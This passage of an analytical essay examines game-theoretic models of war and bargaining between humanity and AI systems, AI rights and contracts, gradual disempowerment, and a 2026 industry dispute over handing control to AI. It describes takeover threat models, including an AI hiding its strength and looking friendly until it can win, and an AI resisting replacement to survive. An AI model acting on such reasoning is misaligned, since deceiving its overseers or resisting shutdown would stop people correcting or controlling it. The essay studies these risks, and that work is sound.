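A rise over two years leads to war, but the same rise over fifteen years leaves room for a deal. The machines end up equally strong in both cases, so the speed of the change is itself a cause of conflict. A sudden jump after a steady period can also lead to war. If the machines' chance of winning stayed at 0.3 for ten years and then jumped to 0.9, people could take everything for almost ten years and attack just before the jump. Attacking would give them an expected 12.5 from the remaining 25 years, against at most 7.5 from peace. For this reason, Goldstein considers sudden jumps in ability among the most dangerous kinds of AI progress.

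People already receive everything AI systems produce, since the systems own nothing. If machines wanted to gain time, they would have nothing extra to offer people until they were strong enough to demand a share of the output.

The other assumptions matter as well. This table returns to the original example, in which the shift is quick.

| Change to the example | People get by fighting now | Most that people can get later | Outcome |
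|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.3 | war |
| Machines' chance rises only to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | deal possible |
| War costs each side 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 | deal possible |
| Trade adds 0.1 in peacetime | 0.5 | 0.4 | war |
| Trade adds 0.3 in peacetime | 0.5 | 0.6 | deal possible |

The result also depends on how one measures the damage from war. Goldstein and Powell assume that war destroys a share of the prize and the winner takes the rest. If war destroys 40%, people get 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 by fighting now and up to 0.46 by waiting, so they would wait. If it destroys 20%, the figures are 0.56 and 0.28, so they would fight. The example therefore shows how a rapid rise in power can cause a war, but it can't be used to estimate how likely such a war is.

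Treating humanity as a single party is a larger simplification. AI companies would lose their income in a war against AI, and a country that shut down its own systems would fall behind its rivals, so people may not attack even when humanity as a whole would gain from it. While AI is weak, attacking it may mean little more than switching it off, and people would lose far less by doing that than by fighting a war.

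Machines whose strength is growing have good reason to avoid a fight. In the example, they get 0.1 from war today and can expect much more if they wait, so they would benefit from looking weak and friendly. But a particular AI system may not be growing stronger. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that an AI that wants to survive and knows a new version will replace it has a reason to act quickly, even if its chances are poor. In Goldstein's model, such an AI is a declining power. A company that replaces its AI systems every few months would keep creating declining powers, unless those systems are indifferent to their own survival or trust their successors to pursue the same aims.

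### Off-switches and limits on war

Some bargains would shift power between the two sides. If an AI agrees to an off-switch, it becomes weaker immediately and has to trust people not to use the switch in the next dispute. If people allow it to improve itself, they have to trust it not to use its new strength against them. Compromise is hard because even a limited right to self-improvement gives the machines more power to demand the rest. States have the same difficulty with strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war.

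If war does break out, both sides may still want to limit it. Goldstein describes the choice with these payoffs, in which the first number goes to people:

| | Machines fight without limits | Machines limit the war |
|---|---|---|
| People fight without limits | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| People limit the war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If people think the machines will hold back with probability q, then holding back is worth 0.4q to people, and fighting without limits is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q). Holding back is better if q is above one half. The machines face the same choice, so holding back is better for each side only if it thinks the other will probably hold back too.

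The economist Thomas Schelling argued that human enemies can limit a war by using obvious stopping points, such as a coastline or the difference between conventional and nuclear weapons. Both sides recognise these lines, and each has something to lose if the other crosses them. An army that spares the enemy's cities hopes the enemy will spare its own. AI might have no cities or civilians to protect, and its data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests publishing a list in advance that pairs each human city with an equivalent group of computers. This might help if the machines valued those computers, but an AI with copies all over the world might not mind losing one group of them.

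### Caps, contracts and votes

The model's most direct remedy is to slow the growth of AI abilities and stop AI from improving AI. In the example, capping the machines' chance of winning at 0.6 makes a deal possible. The machines might welcome a cap, since a rising power can benefit from limiting its own strength if this saves it from attack. But a cap would be as hard to enforce as a slowdown agreed between America and China.

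Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a place in human society, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. He bases this partly on the finding that democracies almost never fight each other. However, that evidence comes entirely from human states, where nobody can create a million new voters by copying one. A separate AI state would allow a clear border, but with its own power stations and chip factories it would depend much less on people, which is the kind of power shift he wants to prevent.

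In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that the law should let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Today an AI with aims of its own would have nothing to lose by fighting, because people can take whatever it earns and switch it off. People have a similar reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein think that a bare promise not to harm AI wouldn't change this, because neither side could rely on it. But contracts can begin with small exchanges in which neither side risks much. If cheating on one contract brings ten times as much as a week of honest trade, anyone who expects more than ten further weeks of business gains more by trading honestly.

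Trade can benefit both sides even if the AI is better at everything. Suppose that in a day an AI can write 100 reports or inspect 20 bridges, while a person can write one report or inspect one bridge. In the time the AI takes to inspect a bridge, it could write five reports. If a person inspects the bridge in exchange for two reports, the AI ends up three reports ahead and the person one report ahead.

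This works only while the AI can't get more bridges inspected by copying itself. If running a copy costs less than feeding a person, people can't earn a living from this trade, though they might still live on property they already own. The gains from trade could therefore disappear when people need them most, just as the machines become strong enough to win a war. Property rights also make AI richer, and wealth is a source of power. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that trade may support peace only when states don't fear that their partners will cut them off. People who depended on AI for food and medicine might have good reason to fear being cut off.

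Contracts look most useful in the middle period that interests Goldstein, when each side can still hurt the other and has something to sell. They would also give an AI a safer way to get what it wants than hiding its aims. This could be valuable even if it worked for only a few years.

### When one side can win safely

In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues that much of the literature on AI risk neglects the danger that an AI might come to see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. Bostrom and others worry mostly about an AI that carries out its assigned goal in a disastrous way. Totschnig had argued in 2019 that living with superintelligence would be a political problem of making peace, and that attempts to control it might provoke the catastrophe they are meant to prevent. This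 agrees with Goldstein's model, in which fear is enough to start a war, but it is a risky basis for giving up control, because people will want to be able to switch off an AI whose aims are dangerous for other reasons.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues doubt that peace could last even if both sides wanted it. Mutual assured destruction no longer keeps the peace once one side can destroy the other with little danger to itself. They therefore expect an AI that wants to survive to keep any deal only until it can take over. They compare such an AI to an invasive species, which can replace the natives instead of depending on them as a predator depends on its prey. Companies are already designing AI to do what people do.

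The bargaining formula gives the same answer. If the machines have a 99% chance of winning and would lose only 0.01 by fighting, they can expect 0.98 from a war, so people can get at most 0.02. Even that share might provide a comfortable living if AI made the world enormously richer. With 200 times today's output, as in the Plan A scenario, it would be four times what people have now. But the machines could offer less, and people would have no threat with which to bargain for more. Goldstein accepts that his model no longer applies at this point, since people don't negotiate with ants.

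Bengio and colleagues conclude that people should either not build superintelligent agents or first find out how to make them safe. They propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. It could also check the actions that other AI systems propose and block dangerous ones. People would not need to bargain with it, but a competitor could still build an agent, since agents earn more.

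### Losing influence without a fight

Slow change makes peace more likely in the model but doesn't protect people's share. Even when the machines take fifteen years to become strong, people get at most 0.3 a year afterwards. People could reach that position without any battle and without fighting ever looking worthwhile.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how this could happen even if no AI tried to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote, shop and choose what to read, and partly because these systems need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does the work and guards the borders, and its owners pay the taxes, governments and companies will have less reason to care what people want. People could no longer bargain by threatening to withhold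 something these institutions need. A general strike would stop almost any country today, but it would hardly matter in the Plan A scenario of 2037, when only 8% of Americans have paid work.

Kulveit and colleagues also think losses in one area would cause losses in others. Companies that earn their money with AI could use that money to lobby for laws that suit them, and AI systems that write most of what people read could make those laws popular. Anyone who refused to go along would lose out to competitors.

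Countries that live on oil give some idea of what might follow. Their governments need little tax from citizens, and many give citizens little say. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive, at least for some decades, after a government stops depending on its people's work. Retired people are another encouraging case, because they keep their pensions without working or serving in the army. However, they vote, and their children and grandchildren do the work on which everyone else depends.

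The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts the argument for another reason. In a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, he wrote that this kind of failure seems implausible if developers can easily make each AI do what its user intends, because people could then rely on AI to look after their interests. He worries more that a few people would use obedient AI to seize power.

Loyal AI advisers would help, especially if everyone had one before losing much influence, but they might not solve the problem of competition. An AI could correctly advise a company's owner to replace the staff, and correctly advise each worker that resisting alone is pointless. To change the outcome, the workers would have to act together while they still had some power. Greenblatt's objection depends on AI advisers also being good at organising agreements among millions of people, which is possible but untested.

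People might also keep their formal powers without being able to use them. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Voters could still change their government, but they wouldn't know which policies had hurt them.

### The dispute of November 2026

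People might also choose to give up control because they expect AI to govern better than they do. AI companies began quarrelling publicly over this idea on 25 November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Supporters compare this to letting self-driving cars drive once they are clearly safer than human drivers.

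Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that people should stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

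Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, he wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and he compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were more efficient. He opposes letting AI govern society but often supports letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would still slow or stop the automation of some tasks, for example if AI were developing its own successors without enough human supervision. Axios, which published the original report, stood by it. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

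He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kinds of products (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). He has a point, since all these companies sell systems that take over more and more work. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him (Constantin, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, 2026).

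Amodei's distinction is clear for a car and a parliament, but much of a government's work consists of tasks. An AI might draft a budget, then decide which benefit claims to pay, then recommend which officials to promote. Each step could save money and leave the elected minister formally in charge. After enough of them, the minister might only be signing what the AI had decided. The test, as with a doctor who relies on AI, is whether people could still do without it. A state whose army, police and tax office all ran on one AI could not overrule it if it refused an order.

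This is also why a voluntary handover runs into the commitment problem. People would give up their power now in return for an AI's promise to treat them well later, when nobody could enforce it. An AI with good aims will keep the promise anyway, but if its developers have misjudged those aims, people will have no way to correct the mistake.

Some people in the industry see a handover as more inevitable than desirable. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, asks how people can keep control of their institutions as AI becomes more capable. He had told a Harvard audience in October that the industry largely accepts a future in which machines run companies and governments, because people share "the intuition that it is inevitable", as The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline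 Humans* (2026). In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes a developer at a leading laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than extinction. That choice leaves out the options of delay and of keeping AI limited enough to control.

It is uncertain how common such views are. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. This is one writer's estimate, and it is easy to mistake people who expect a handover for people who want one. Williams infers from the writings of Amodei and other Anthropic leaders that they still favour the idea, but Amodei has now publicly committed to the opposite position, and critics can hold him to it.

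The philosopher Émile Torres objects that companies are making such choices for everyone else. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) argues that AI companies talk about respecting democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. This objection applies even to an AI that works exactly as its makers intended, since most people had no say in those intentions. Torres has also long criticised people who would welcome digital minds as humanity's successors, because a peaceful replacement would still end humanity. Williams writes that the public strongly opposes a handover, so voters would probably reject one if a government asked them. They would not get that chance if companies and ministries each handed over a few decisions at a time.
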